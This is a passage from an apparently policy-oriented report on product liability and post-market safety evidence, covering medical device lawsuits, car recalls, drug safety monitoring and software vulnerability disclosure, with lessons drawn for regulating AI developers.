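A fall in patents may mean that society lost useful products, avoided dangerous ones, or both. If liability stops 36 new devices, of which 30 would each have brought a net benefit of $10 million and six would each have done a net harm of $60 million, society loses $300 million of benefits but avoids $360 million of harm. If only three of the 36 were harmful, the patent count would be the same, but society would lose $330 million of benefits and avoid $180 million of harm.

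Galasso and Luo estimate the lost benefits from implants at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the injuries that the missing devices might have caused. The missing devices probably included many good ones. The number of both valuable and less valuable patents fell, and suppliers withdrew because lawsuits were expensive, whether or not a particular implant was dangerous.

The 14% fall in patents under damage caps is harder to interpret. In Galasso and Luo's model, some of the devices that doctors buy out of fear of lawsuits do little for patients, so losing them does society little harm. They also found no significant effect on the patents that later inventors cited most. But devices often prevent lawsuits by preventing injuries, and patent counts don't distinguish these devices from the ones that do little for patients.

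### New devices during a lawsuit

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020 to study what companies do after patients sue them. In their summary for the Cato Institute (2024), a US think tank, they count 37 mass litigations involving 16 companies and 215,483 individual cases.

A typical mass litigation lasted about seven years, during which the defendant was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the affected category. Its competitors in that category also became less likely to apply, by about half as much. Applications recovered starting around the second year after the cases ended, and the companies' other products were unaffected.

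The companies kept patenting during the lawsuits, and a larger share of their patents concerned safety. Devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits also had fewer reported deaths and injuries. Without figures on how many patients received each device, it is hard to know how much of that drop was due to safer devices.

Lawyers' advice seems to cause part of the delay. A redesign can help victims argue that the original was defective, so a company may hold back a safer version until the lawsuits end. Ben-Shahar's model predicts the same reluctance about recalls.

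The study also contains direct evidence that companies face fewer lawsuits when the public can't see the harm. From 1999 to 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration let makers of about 100 types of device report many malfunctions and injuries in summaries that it didn't publish. The agency received 5.8 million reports this way. Companies with more published reports were more likely to face mass litigation, while unpublished reports made no difference.

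Secrecy therefore lowers the share of harm a company bears, even when a regulator has the information. Most records of AI failures are in developers' private logs, where victims' lawyers can't search for a pattern before deciding whether to sue.

### What happens when cars are recalled

A company's owners can lose money over a defect even if no victim sues, because investors may sell its shares. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, studied share prices around recalls of cars and drugs. Shareholders lost much more than the direct cost of the recalls, which suggested that investors react strongly to defects. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls. They corrected the classification of some, excluded those too close to other recall news, and found much weaker evidence of losses.

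A large fall in the share price when a company announces a recall would give managers a reason to avoid defects, but also a reason to delay admitting them. Jarrell and Peltzman found that competitors' shares fell as well, so companies that could not have prevented the defect bore part of the loss.

Manufacturers start about 80% of US car recalls, and the road safety regulator starts the rest, according to Spier. Rupp and Taylor (2002), in *Who initiates recalls and who cares?*, examined recalls at the six largest manufacturers from 1980 to 1998. The manufacturers were more likely to start inexpensive recalls. The regulator tended to start recalls that involved more cars, older models, less serious hazards or companies in financial trouble.

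A model that Rupp and Taylor published alongside the study explains most of this pattern. A manufacturer recalls a car if

*r* · *G* ≤ *q* · *L*

where *r* is the cost of a repair, *G* is the fraction of owners who respond, *L* is the expected liability per car without a recall, and *q* is the chance that the company stays solvent long enough to pay. Suppose a repair costs $600, 70% of owners respond and *L* is $1,000. The recall costs $420 per car sold, so a financially secure company goes ahead. A company with a 40% chance of surviving expects to pay only $400 if it does nothing, so it does nothing.

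That company also has no reason to pay engineers to investigate, because it wouldn't act on what they found. Rupp and Taylor conclude that a regulator with a small budget should investigate dangerous defects that the manufacturer has little reason to look into, such as those that are expensive to repair. It does less good by simply investigating the most dangerous cars, since manufacturers will usually examine those themselves. The same advice would suit a public body that tests AI models.

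Owners bear some of the cost of a recall too. The repair is free but takes time, and a 1987 study by Hartman, which Spier cites, found that recalls reduced the resale prices of the affected models. According to a 2004 estimate, a third of recalled vehicles are never repaired, and the share is far higher for toys, appliances and child seats. Rupp and Taylor found that owners responded most to dangerous defects that made the news.

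The Cato Institute's *Do auto recalls benefit public* (2009) estimates that correcting recalled vehicles costs manufacturers well over $12 billion a year in the United States, or 1–3% of revenue. That estimate is probably too high because it is based on total warranty spending, which also covers ordinary repairs.

### The General Motors ignition switch

In 2014, General Motors began recalling about 2.6 million cars with a faulty ignition switch it had known about for roughly a decade. The switch could slip out of the "run" position during driving, which turned off the engine and disabled the airbags. GM engineers knew by 2005 that cars were stalling, but the company rejected proposed repairs, partly because of their cost. In 2006 an engineer approved a better switch without changing its part number, so later investigators struggled to see why newer cars were safer.

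| Who | What they lost, paid or received |
|---|---|
| Victims | GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, and paid about $595 million, or $1.5 million per claim on average |
| Car owners | They drove unsafe cars for years. In 2020 they settled claims over lost resale value for about $120 million |
| GM | About $2.5 billion in penalties and settlements by 2019, according to Galasso and Luo, including $900 million to the US government |
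| Creditors of the old GM | A trust set up for them after the company's 2009 bankruptcy agreed to contribute up to $50 million to the owners' settlement |

GM's shareholders bore most of the $2.5 billion, although $300 million of it went to investors who said GM had misled them. GM's bankruptcy made it less certain that victims would be paid at all. The new company that bought GM's business argued that the sale protected it from claims about older cars. An appeals court rejected this argument for claims about the ignition switch in 2016, seven years after the sale.

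Even at $100 a car, replacing the switches early in all 2.6 million cars would have cost $260 million, about a tenth of what GM later paid. But GM's staff didn't make that comparison in 2005. They treated the stalling as an inconvenience to customers because they hadn't realised that it also disabled the airbags. Greater liability might have led them to investigate further, but they would still have had to work out which of many seemingly minor complaints was the deadly one. AI developers that receive thousands of reports of odd behaviour have the same difficulty.

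### Prevention before sale and behaviour afterwards

The laboratory experiments measure accident prevention, but only for dangers that people already know about. The studies of damage caps and implants examine which products companies develop, but they measure patents rather than safety. Galasso and Luo also cite a 1993 study by Viscusi and Moore, which found that large US companies with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research and development. None of these studies measures how much a company spends looking for unknown flaws.

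The study of device lawsuits, the work on share prices and recalls, and the GM case all concern what happens after a defect comes to light. Galasso and Luo caution against treating this evidence as interchangeable with evidence on the threat of lawsuits, because a lawsuit can slow down the company fighting it, while the threat of one leads other companies to take more care in advance.

A recall can still improve later products. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert studied 27 car makers from 1995 to 2011. Larger recalls were followed by fewer injuries and fewer recalls, partly because the later cars were more reliable. Some of that improvement might have happened anyway, since an unusually bad year is often followed by a better one.

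## What drug safety records show

Drug companies have less choice about how hard to look for problems after a sale than car makers, who mostly decide for themselves, because regulators expect trials to miss some side effects. In the EU, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates medicines before approval and monitors them afterwards, which is called pharmacovigilance, according to its *Safety of medicines* (2025). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does both in the United States.

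### From clinical trials to withdrawal

| Step | What happens | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | Volunteers take the drug, and researchers compare them with people taking a placebo or another treatment | Mostly the company |
| Approval | The regulator decides whether the benefits outweigh the known risks | Companies, through fees, and taxpayers |
| Spontaneous reports | Doctors, pharmacists and patients report suspected side effects | The people reporting, in unpaid time, and the company and regulator that process the reports |
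| Signal detection | Analysts look for side effects that come up unusually often with one drug | The company and the regulator |
| Required follow-up studies | The company investigates a particular worry in more patients or over a longer time | The company |
| Label change or withdrawal | Doctors get a new warning, or the drug leaves the market | The company, in lost sales, and patients who have to switch |

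Taxpayers alone paid for US drug reviews until 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies. The fee for a new application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to about $2.4 million in 2016, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration: Review for the Emergency Physician*. In return, companies got faster decisions. The median approval time fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 months within two years of the new law.

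Analysts can't tell from reports alone how common a side effect is, because they don't know how many cases went unreported. Instead, they compare the reports for different drugs. Suppose 2% of the reports about one drug mention liver failure, compared with 0.5% of the reports about all other drugs. That fourfold difference is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the drug causes liver failure, because news coverage can create the same pattern by prompting more people to report.

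### What a trial of 3,000 people can rule out

Suppose 3,000 people take a new drug in trials and none of them suffers liver failure. As with test conversations, a problem with a true rate of *r* goes unseen among *n* people with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for a small *r* gives

*r* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this upper limit on the true rate, at the usual 95% standard of confidence, the rule of three. It is also where the limit of 3 in 10,000 for test conversations came from.

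If no one in a trial of 3,000 people develops liver failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of that side effect is about one in 1,000. A side effect that common has a 5% chance of never appearing in a trial that size. If two million people later took the drug, that rate would mean about 2,000 cases of liver failure. A side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000 would go unseen in 74% of such trials.

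Many trials are smaller than this. The medical news site MDedge reports that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. A six-month trial cannot reveal a harm that takes a year to develop, however many patients it enrols.

The rule of three also doesn't help with harms that are common even without the drug. Suppose five in every 1,000 patients would have a heart attack without the drug, and the drug raises this to 7.5. In a trial with 1,500 patients in each group, researchers would expect about eight heart attacks without the drug and 11 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among two million users, the same increase would mean 5,000 extra heart attacks.

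### Safety problems after approval

Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. By February 2017, 32% of them had needed a new boxed warning (the strongest kind on a US label), a public safety notice or withdrawal, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017). The median time from approval to the first of these actions was 4.2 years.

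Only three of the 123 actions were withdrawals. Two of those drugs posed risks to the heart, and the third could cause a rare, fatal brain infection, according to Drug Discovery & Development's *One in three drugs found to pose safety risks post FDA approval*. For most of the others, a warning let patients who benefited keep taking the drug. A later safety problem therefore doesn't usually mean that approval was a mistake.

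*Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs* (Brennan, 2017) reports that problems were more common among psychiatric drugs and biologics, which come from living cells. Problems were also more common after accelerated approval, which lets a drug onto the market on preliminary evidence of benefit. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them (69%), but this count includes ordinary label warnings, which Downing's team left out.

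*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 560 drugs approved through 2019 to examine whether a 2007 law that strengthened the FDA's monitoring had made a difference. The FDA acted within five years on 21% of drugs approved before the law took effect and 14% of those approved after it, a gap that could be due to chance.

Among drugs the FDA acted on within five years, the median delay before the first action fell from 3.1 years before the law to 1.8 years after it. If a drug harms people at a steady rate, the shorter delay cuts the harm done before the first action by about 40%. The later drugs may have differed in other ways, so the law may not explain the whole drop.

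For drugs launched after 1960 that at least one country later withdrew, the median gap between the first reported side effect and the first withdrawal was three years, according to *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*. Drugs whose side effects were reported earlier were not withdrawn any faster after the first report.

### Most side effects go unreported

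*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study looked for side effects intensively, for example by checking patients' records, and then counted how many had reached the reporting system. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and it was still 85% for specific serious reactions to particular drugs.

A regulator can't simply multiply reports by a fixed number to estimate total cases, because the share of cases that go unreported varies widely from study to study. At the median of 94%, 60 reports would mean 1,000 cases. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, so the same 60 reports could mean anywhere from about 330 to 3,000 cases.

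Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug‐induced' disorders*, compared British reports of 20 types of drug reaction with hospital records. Doctors generally reported too few reactions, but the shortfall seemed smaller for fatal ones, so deaths may be easier to count. For some types, there were more reports than hospital cases, so the hospital records were incomplete too.

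### Approvals close to a deadline

In exchange for company fees, the FDA promised to decide on 90% of new drug applications by a deadline, now usually ten months. In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that 14% of drugs approved just before the deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs.

After the FDA found errors in the data, Carpenter's corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* (2008). Those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so the result depends heavily on how researchers classify a few cases.

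Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found the same pattern over a longer period. They suggest that officials rush the last stage of review, when they settle the label's warnings and the plans for managing risks. A missed deadline is immediately obvious, while the harm from a poor decision emerges slowly or not at all. They accept that deadlines could still do more good than harm by getting useful drugs to patients sooner.

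In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute the finding. After correcting the data and accounting for other differences between drugs, they found no reliable link between time pressure and later safety problems. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so both the agency's critics and its defenders had a stake in the dispute.

Cohen, Gurun and Li report in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, and that drugs approved at those times have more harmful effects. The official deadlines didn't explain the pattern, according to *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects* in Becker's Hospital Review. The FDA replied that it had spread its approvals more evenly since 1992.

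The evidence that official deadlines make drugs less safe is therefore weak, but it is reasonable to worry about rushed reviews in general. The same worry applies to AI developers, since a planned launch date can cut testing short.

### Follow-up studies that finish late

At the end of September 2024, companies had 1,636 required studies open, and 30% were behind their original schedule, according to the FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*. About 25% of the studies of serious risks were late, compared with 41% of the studies in children. The other 70% is less reassuring than it looks, because more than half of the studies counted as on schedule weren't due to start yet.

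Of 316 studies that the FDA required in fiscal year 2018, companies had fulfilled 35% six years later and were late with 24%. The FDA had dropped another 20%, for instance because a study was no longer feasible or useful.

People who disagree about whether studies are late are often counting different things. In a dispute reported by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, researchers said that companies had completed only 54% of studies after five to six years. FDA officials answered that 88% of required studies were progressing on schedule, which can also be true if the schedules are long.

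Accelerated approval depends most on follow-up because patients take the drug while its benefit is still uncertain. According to the medical news site HCPLive, 54 of 100 confirmatory trials completed or due before September 2021 were late. Eglovitch (2023) reports in *Study: Half of confirmatory studies for accelerated approvals are late* that companies faced few consequences.

*Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes work by Maximilian Siebert and colleagues that provides the most favourable recent figures. Companies had completed 76 of 88 follow-up trials for drugs approved from 2016 to 2023. But they published the results of only 75% of completed safety trials, compared with 94% of trials on how well drugs work. The sample was much smaller than the FDA's.

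Late studies matter because many produce useful results. *New Drug Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments in the US* (2022), a review of earlier research, concludes that over half gave doctors new information or led to regulatory action. A company can't sell a drug until it finishes the trials required for approval. After approval, it earns the same revenue while a study is late, and bad results could reduce that revenue.

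### Vioxx

Merck launched the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. The first warning came in 2000, when a trial of about 8,000 people with arthritis found that those taking Vioxx had roughly four times as many heart attacks as those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, which the trial couldn't rule out because nobody in it took a placebo. The label got a warning in 2002.

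Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial confirmed that the drug raised the risk of heart problems. Ben-Shahar notes that the trial was designed to test whether Vioxx helped prevent cancer, not to study heart risks.

| Who | What they lost, paid or received |
|---|---|
| Patients | From about 15,000 extra heart attacks to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease, depending on the estimate |
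| People who had sued | $4.85 billion from a 2007 settlement, or roughly $100,000 for each of about 47,000 claims, before lawyers' fees |
| US federal and state governments | $950 million from Merck in 2011, to settle criminal and civil cases over its marketing of Vioxx |
| Merck's shareholders | Over a quarter of the share price on the day of the withdrawal, and the cost of the payments above |

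The lower estimate of harm comes from figures Ben-Shahar cites from the week after the withdrawal: 7.5 extra heart attacks per 1,000 users, and at most two million people taking the drug. For the higher one, the FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated in 2005 that there were 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States over the drug's five years on the market. They applied the increase in risk seen in trials to everyone who had taken Vioxx. Merck objected that trial results couldn't be extended to all users in this way.

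The share of the harm that Merck paid for depends on which estimate is right. If each case did $500,000 of harm, an assumption for illustration, the settlement covered about 65% of the harm on the lower estimate and 11% on Graham's lowest figure.

To qualify for the settlement, people needed medical proof of a heart attack or stroke, and evidence that they had received at least 30 Vioxx pills and taken the drug within two weeks of falling ill. The settlement excluded people with other injuries, people who hadn't made a claim in time and most patients outside the United States. Some of those paid would have had a heart attack anyway. If a drug doubles the risk, half of the heart attacks among its users have another cause, but doctors can't tell which ones the drug caused.

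### Vaccine injuries and compensation without fault

The United States compensates many people injured by vaccines without requiring proof that anyone was careless. Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, after lawsuits had led several companies to stop making childhood vaccines. A tax on vaccines funds it. The tax is 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a dose of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine carries $2.25. Buyers of vaccines, including public health programmes, therefore pay to compensate the few people who are injured.

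An official table lists known injuries and how soon after vaccination they appear. If a claimant's injury matches the table, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government shows another cause. Other claimants have to prove that the vaccine caused their injury, which is often the hardest part of a case. The programme also pays lawyers for reasonable claims that fail, so people with little money can bring claims.

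The programme has paid out more than $5 billion, but its limits are strict. Claimants normally must file within three years of their first symptom. Payments for pain and suffering are capped at $250,000. Congress set that cap in 1986, and it would be about three times as high if it had kept up with inflation. A separate programme covers Covid-19 vaccines, with a one-year filing deadline and no payment for pain and suffering. By mid-2024, people had filed more than 13,000 claims there over Covid-19 vaccines and treatments, and fewer than 100 had received money.

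A similar fund for AI could pay victims who can't show which company was at fault. It would work best for well-understood injuries, since injuries from a newly discovered flaw wouldn't be in its table of covered injuries. It could also weaken the incentive to look for flaws. The vaccine tax is the same for safer and riskier vaccines, and manufacturers have a reason to be careful mainly because the FDA can refuse or withdraw approval. An AI fund with a flat levy and no such regulator would give developers little reason to test.

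### How far drug monitoring suits AI

In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop proposed FDA-style oversight of the most capable general-purpose models, both before and after release. Carpenter, who led the deadline studies, was more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell argued that simply copying the FDA's approach would suit AI badly because the regulated product is hard to define, nobody can list the possible harms in advance, and several companies share responsibility for the finished system.

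AI models also change more often than drugs. Every Vioxx pill of a given strength was essentially the same, so reports from 2000 and 2004 could be combined. A developer may change a hosted model several times a year, and evidence about one version may not apply to the next. If AI flaws took 4.2 years to lead to a warning, most of the affected models would no longer be in use.

But evidence of a problem can build up much faster for AI than for a drug. If users report 6% of cases, as in the median study of side effects, the failure that happens 100 times a day would produce 50 reports in just over a week. If a drug has two million users and one in 1,000 has a particular side effect each year, 50 reports would take about five months at the same reporting rate. The AI reports would still have to reach one place, and someone would have to recognise them as the same problem. When users report to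 many different deployers, neither is likely unless the law or a contract requires deployers to pass reports on.

Developers of hosted models also know how many conversations take place, whereas drug regulators often have to estimate how many people took a medicine. But developers usually don't know what happened after a conversation. A log may contain dangerous medical advice but no record of whether anyone followed it. Prescription and hospital records let researchers compare patients who took a drug with those who didn't, but no such records exist for third parties harmed by somebody else's AI agent. Linking logs to medical records would help, but it would seriously compromise privacy.

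Drug approval is harder to apply to AI than drug monitoring is. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, and a doctor usually decides who should take it. People use a general-purpose AI model for thousands of tasks, most of them harmless, so a ten-month review of every version would delay a lot of benefit to catch a few dangers. Approval suits narrower products better, such as software that reads medical scans, and the FDA already reviews some of this software as a medical device.

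Without an approval requirement, though, a regulator has less power to make developers investigate. The late follow-up studies show how much of that power a regulator loses once a company can sell its product, even when the law still requires the research. For hosted models, a regulator could regain some of that power by limiting how many people may use a new model until the developer delivers the required studies.

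## What software vulnerability records show

Software companies can release a product without anyone's approval, and their customers expect it to contain some security flaws. Outsiders find many of these flaws. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to the vendor (the company or project that publishes the software) and makes it public after an agreed time or once a fix exists. Decades of these reports show what happens between the discovery of a flaw and its repair.

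### Who pays at each step

| Step | What happens | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The vendor's staff, an outside researcher or an attacker finds the flaw | The vendor, the researcher in unpaid time, or the first victims |
| Private report | The researcher contacts the vendor, sometimes through a public coordinator | The researcher, who may risk a lawsuit, and the vendor, which has to check the report |
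| Fix | The vendor writes and tests a patch | The vendor, and any customers whom attackers reach in the meantime |
| Publication | The vendor or researcher describes the flaw | The vendor, in reputation, and customers who haven't installed the patch |
| Installation | Customers test the patch, install it and restart their systems | Customers, in staff time and interrupted work |

The first victims of a software flaw are in the worst position because no patch exists yet. They usually bear the loss, since software contracts limit what the vendor owes. Once a patch is out, installing it could often prevent later attacks, but the people harmed may not be the ones who failed to install it. In 2017, attackers exploited a flaw in software used by Britain's National Health Service more than a month after a patch came out. Hospitals cancelled thousands of operations, and patients and taxpayers bore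 the loss.

### How long to give the vendor

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled how much time a vendor should get to patch a flaw before it is made public. Patching faster costs the vendor more but benefits its customers. A vendor that bears only part of its customers' losses usually takes longer than is best for society. A public body can hurry the vendor by setting a date on which the flaw will be published.

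For example, suppose a patch that takes *t* days costs the vendor $9 million divided by *t*. While the flaw is secret, the few attackers who know about it do $10,000 of harm a day, and the vendor bears a quarter of this. The vendor therefore minimises

9,000,000/*t* + 2,500*t*

and takes 60 days. Society would count the full $10,000 a day, which makes 30 days best. If the flaw becomes public before the patch is ready, more attackers use it and the harm rises to $100,000 a day.

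| Deadline | Patch arrives | Cost of the patch | Harm to customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 60 | $150,000 | $600,000 | $750,000 |
| 30 days | Day 30 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| 10 days | Day 19 | $474,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,474,000 |

A deadline that is too short can be worse than none. With a 30-day deadline, the vendor finishes on time because each day of lateness would cost it $25,000. With a 10-day deadline, finishing on time would cost even more than being late, so the vendor finishes late and customers spend nine days exposed to a publicly known flaw.

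Arora and colleagues also found that a longer deadline doesn't always produce a better patch. The best deadline is shorter if some customers can protect themselves without a patch, for instance by switching off a feature, although customers who can't may suffer more attacks. The CERT Coordination Center, a US body that passes reports to vendors, normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90.

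### Whether publication speeds up repairs

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) uses a statistical model of how long vendors took to patch flaws. The data combine records from the CERT Coordination Center and SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerabilities. A vendor that hadn't yet patched a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment if the flaw was public than if it wasn't.

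If the chance of a patch is 1% a day while a flaw is secret, half of all flaws take more than 69 days to fix. If the chance is 2.5% a day when the flaw is public, this falls to about 27 days. Publication may not cause the entire difference, because flaws that become public early may differ from the rest. For example, attackers may already be using them. Vendors also fixed severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were quicker than companies selling closed software.

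The threat of legislation also seems to make vendors patch faster, as Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012) found in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*. Vendors in their study were slower to fix flaws that could disable a system than flaws that let attackers read or change data.

Vendors also lose market value when flaws are made public. Telang and Wattal (2007), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*, found an average loss of about 0.6% when a flaw was announced. For a company worth $10 billion, this is $60 million, none of which goes to customers. The loss was larger if the flaw was severe or if no patch was ready, which gives vendors a reason to cooperate with researchers who report privately. But the prospect of losing market value also gives vendors a reason to stay quiet about flaws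 that only their own staff know about.

### Customers who don't install the patch

A patch protects only the customers who install it. In *Upgraded Software and Embedded Improvements*, Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein (2024) tracked more than 150,000 medium and large US organisations that ran their websites on Apache, a free web server program, from 2000 to 2018. They identified each site's software version from the Internet Archive's regular copies of websites.

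Although every update was free, 57% of the organisations used versions with severe flaws when secure versions were available. Nearly 76% put off at least one such update for six months or more. Some servers may have been set up in ways that blocked an attack, so the figures don't measure how many were in danger.

The cost of updating explained more of the delay than the value of what was at risk did. Organisations that used cloud hosting had fewer flaws, while busy websites and those that made money online had more. Organisations installed small updates and security-only updates faster. Much of the variation came from lasting, unexplained differences between organisations.

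Customers may also ignore harm to others. Suppose an update costs a company $5,000 in staff time and prevents $3,000 of expected harm to the company and $4,000 to people whose data it holds. The company won't install it, although society would gain $2,000. If the vendor had to pay half of the installation cost, the company would install it.

*Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) compares three policies: making vendors liable for customers' patching costs, making vendors liable for damage from attacks, and having government set security standards. If a vendor paid for all the damage, its customers would have no financial reason to install patches. But sharing patching costs doesn't help people who are attacked before a patch exists, so the best policy depends partly on how common such attacks are.

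Charging the vendor is hardly possible for Apache, because volunteers and a non-profit foundation produce it. Some open-weight models have the same problem. Murciano-Goroff and colleagues suggest that automatic updating, for example through cloud services, could reduce the delay in installing updates. They also suggest that vendors could reveal less about the flaws each update fixes, since attackers often respond to this information faster than customers do.

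### The CrowdStrike outage

Automatic updates can also spread a mistake to everyone at once. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update within about 80 minutes, but customers had to repair many of the machines by hand. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover 10–20% of this.

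Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights because of a computer outage, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Delta claims $550 million in lost revenue and extra costs, though Gizmodo reports that it saved $50 million on fuel. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the court to limit damages to a few million dollars, according to the news site 2LT. A $5 million payment, for example, would cover 1% of Delta's claimed net loss of $500 million. Most security vendors' contracts exclude or cap such damages, a commentator told Security Management.

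Courts often refuse to apply these caps to gross negligence, which is probably why Delta is trying to prove it. In May 2025, a Georgia judge allowed that claim and a computer trespass claim to continue. The judge dismissed the product liability claim, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. The two sides were still gathering evidence when CrowdStrike published its report for the quarter ending in April 2026.

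Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. If so, the cap on damages doesn't explain the failure well. If CrowdStrike had to pay even one percent of the $5.4 billion in losses, it would owe $54 million. At a one in 1,000 chance of such an outage, its expected cost would be $54,000, far more than the cost of testing one computer. CrowdStrike's review found that a bug in its checking program had let the faulty file through. Greater liability might have led the company to check that program more carefully, but its staff apparently didn't know about the bug.

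CrowdStrike has sued Delta in return, blaming Delta's negligence for the number of cancellations. United Airlines recovered after cancelling far fewer flights, about 1,600, which gives this argument some support, although the airlines' systems differ. The developer of a faulty AI update would probably argue the same if the deployer could have limited the damage by keeping a backup.

Insurers bore most of United Airlines' losses from the CrowdStrike outage. United puts its covered loss at $113.7 million and must bear the first $50 million of any loss itself, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). Seven insurers paid, and United is suing an eighth, Homesite, for $5 million. Homesite says third parties had already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer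 Says*. Two years after the outage, both companies are still paying lawyers over the $5 million.

Passengers have recovered nothing from CrowdStrike in court. A federal judge dismissed their class action in June 2025, and an appeals court upheld the decision in May 2026. The judge held that the federal law barring state-law claims related to airline services applies even when passengers sue CrowdStrike instead of an airline. United did spend $20.4 million on meals, hotels, refunds and travel credits for the more than 200,000 passengers it left stranded, or about $100 each. It says the US Department of Transportation required this and threatened penalties of $75,000 per violation.

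CrowdStrike spent $178 million on the incident, after insurance, over its two financial years to January 2026, according to the *Commitments and Contingencies* section of its 2026 annual report. It spent another $18 million in the next three months. The total, which includes legal fees, is less than 4% of Parametrix's estimate. CrowdStrike also gave customers special deals to keep their business, and its insurers are covering the few settlements it has offered. Courts have dismissed the investors' lawsuits, but Delta's case could still change these figures considerably.

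### What vendors must report in the EU

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires vendors of most software and connected devices sold in the EU to report some security problems to the authorities. Under the Act's timetable, the reporting duties started on 11 September 2026 and cover products already on the market. Most of the Act's other requirements start on 11 December 2027.

When a vendor learns that an attacker is exploiting a flaw in its product, it must:

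- send an early warning within 24 hours
- send a fuller notification within 72 hours
- send a final report within 14 days of having a fix or another way to reduce the risk

The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents, for which a final report is due a month after the fuller notification. The vendor must report to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also tell affected users. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

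The reporting duty doesn't cover a flaw that nobody has exploited yet. It also begins only when the vendor learns of an attack, so a vendor that monitors its product poorly will have less to report. From December 2027, vendors will have to look for flaws more actively, provide free security updates and, where feasible, keep these updates separate from new features. The Apache evidence suggests that customers will install security updates faster when they are separate.

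The Act's reporting duties are poorly suited to many AI flaws. They apply only when there is a malicious attacker, so a model that gives dangerous medical advice to an ordinary user doesn't trigger them, though separate AI laws require some incident reports. The Act also generally leaves out services that run entirely online. It can cover an AI app that people install, including the servers the app depends on, but usually not a model people use only through a website.

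### Bug bounties and cheaper searches

Many vendors pay outsiders a reward, or bug bounty, for each valid flaw they report. This moves much of the cost of searching onto the people who search. In the worked example from earlier, the developer has to bear 46% of the harm before it will pay for a $2 million test. If it could instead pay a $500,000 bounty only when somebody finds the flaw, it would do so if it bore more than

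(3 + 0.5) / 50 = 7%

Finding each flaw would cost searchers $20 million in tests, so they wouldn't look for this one. Bounties work best for flaws that outsiders can find cheaply or enjoy looking for.

Estimates in *Hacking for Good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) imply that doubling the bounty on the platform HackerOne raises the number of reports by only about 7–15%. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from Google. After Google raised its highest rewards by up to 200% in July 2024, it received more reports of serious flaws, both from experienced participants and from skilled newcomers. Money may therefore influence what people look for more than how many reports they send.

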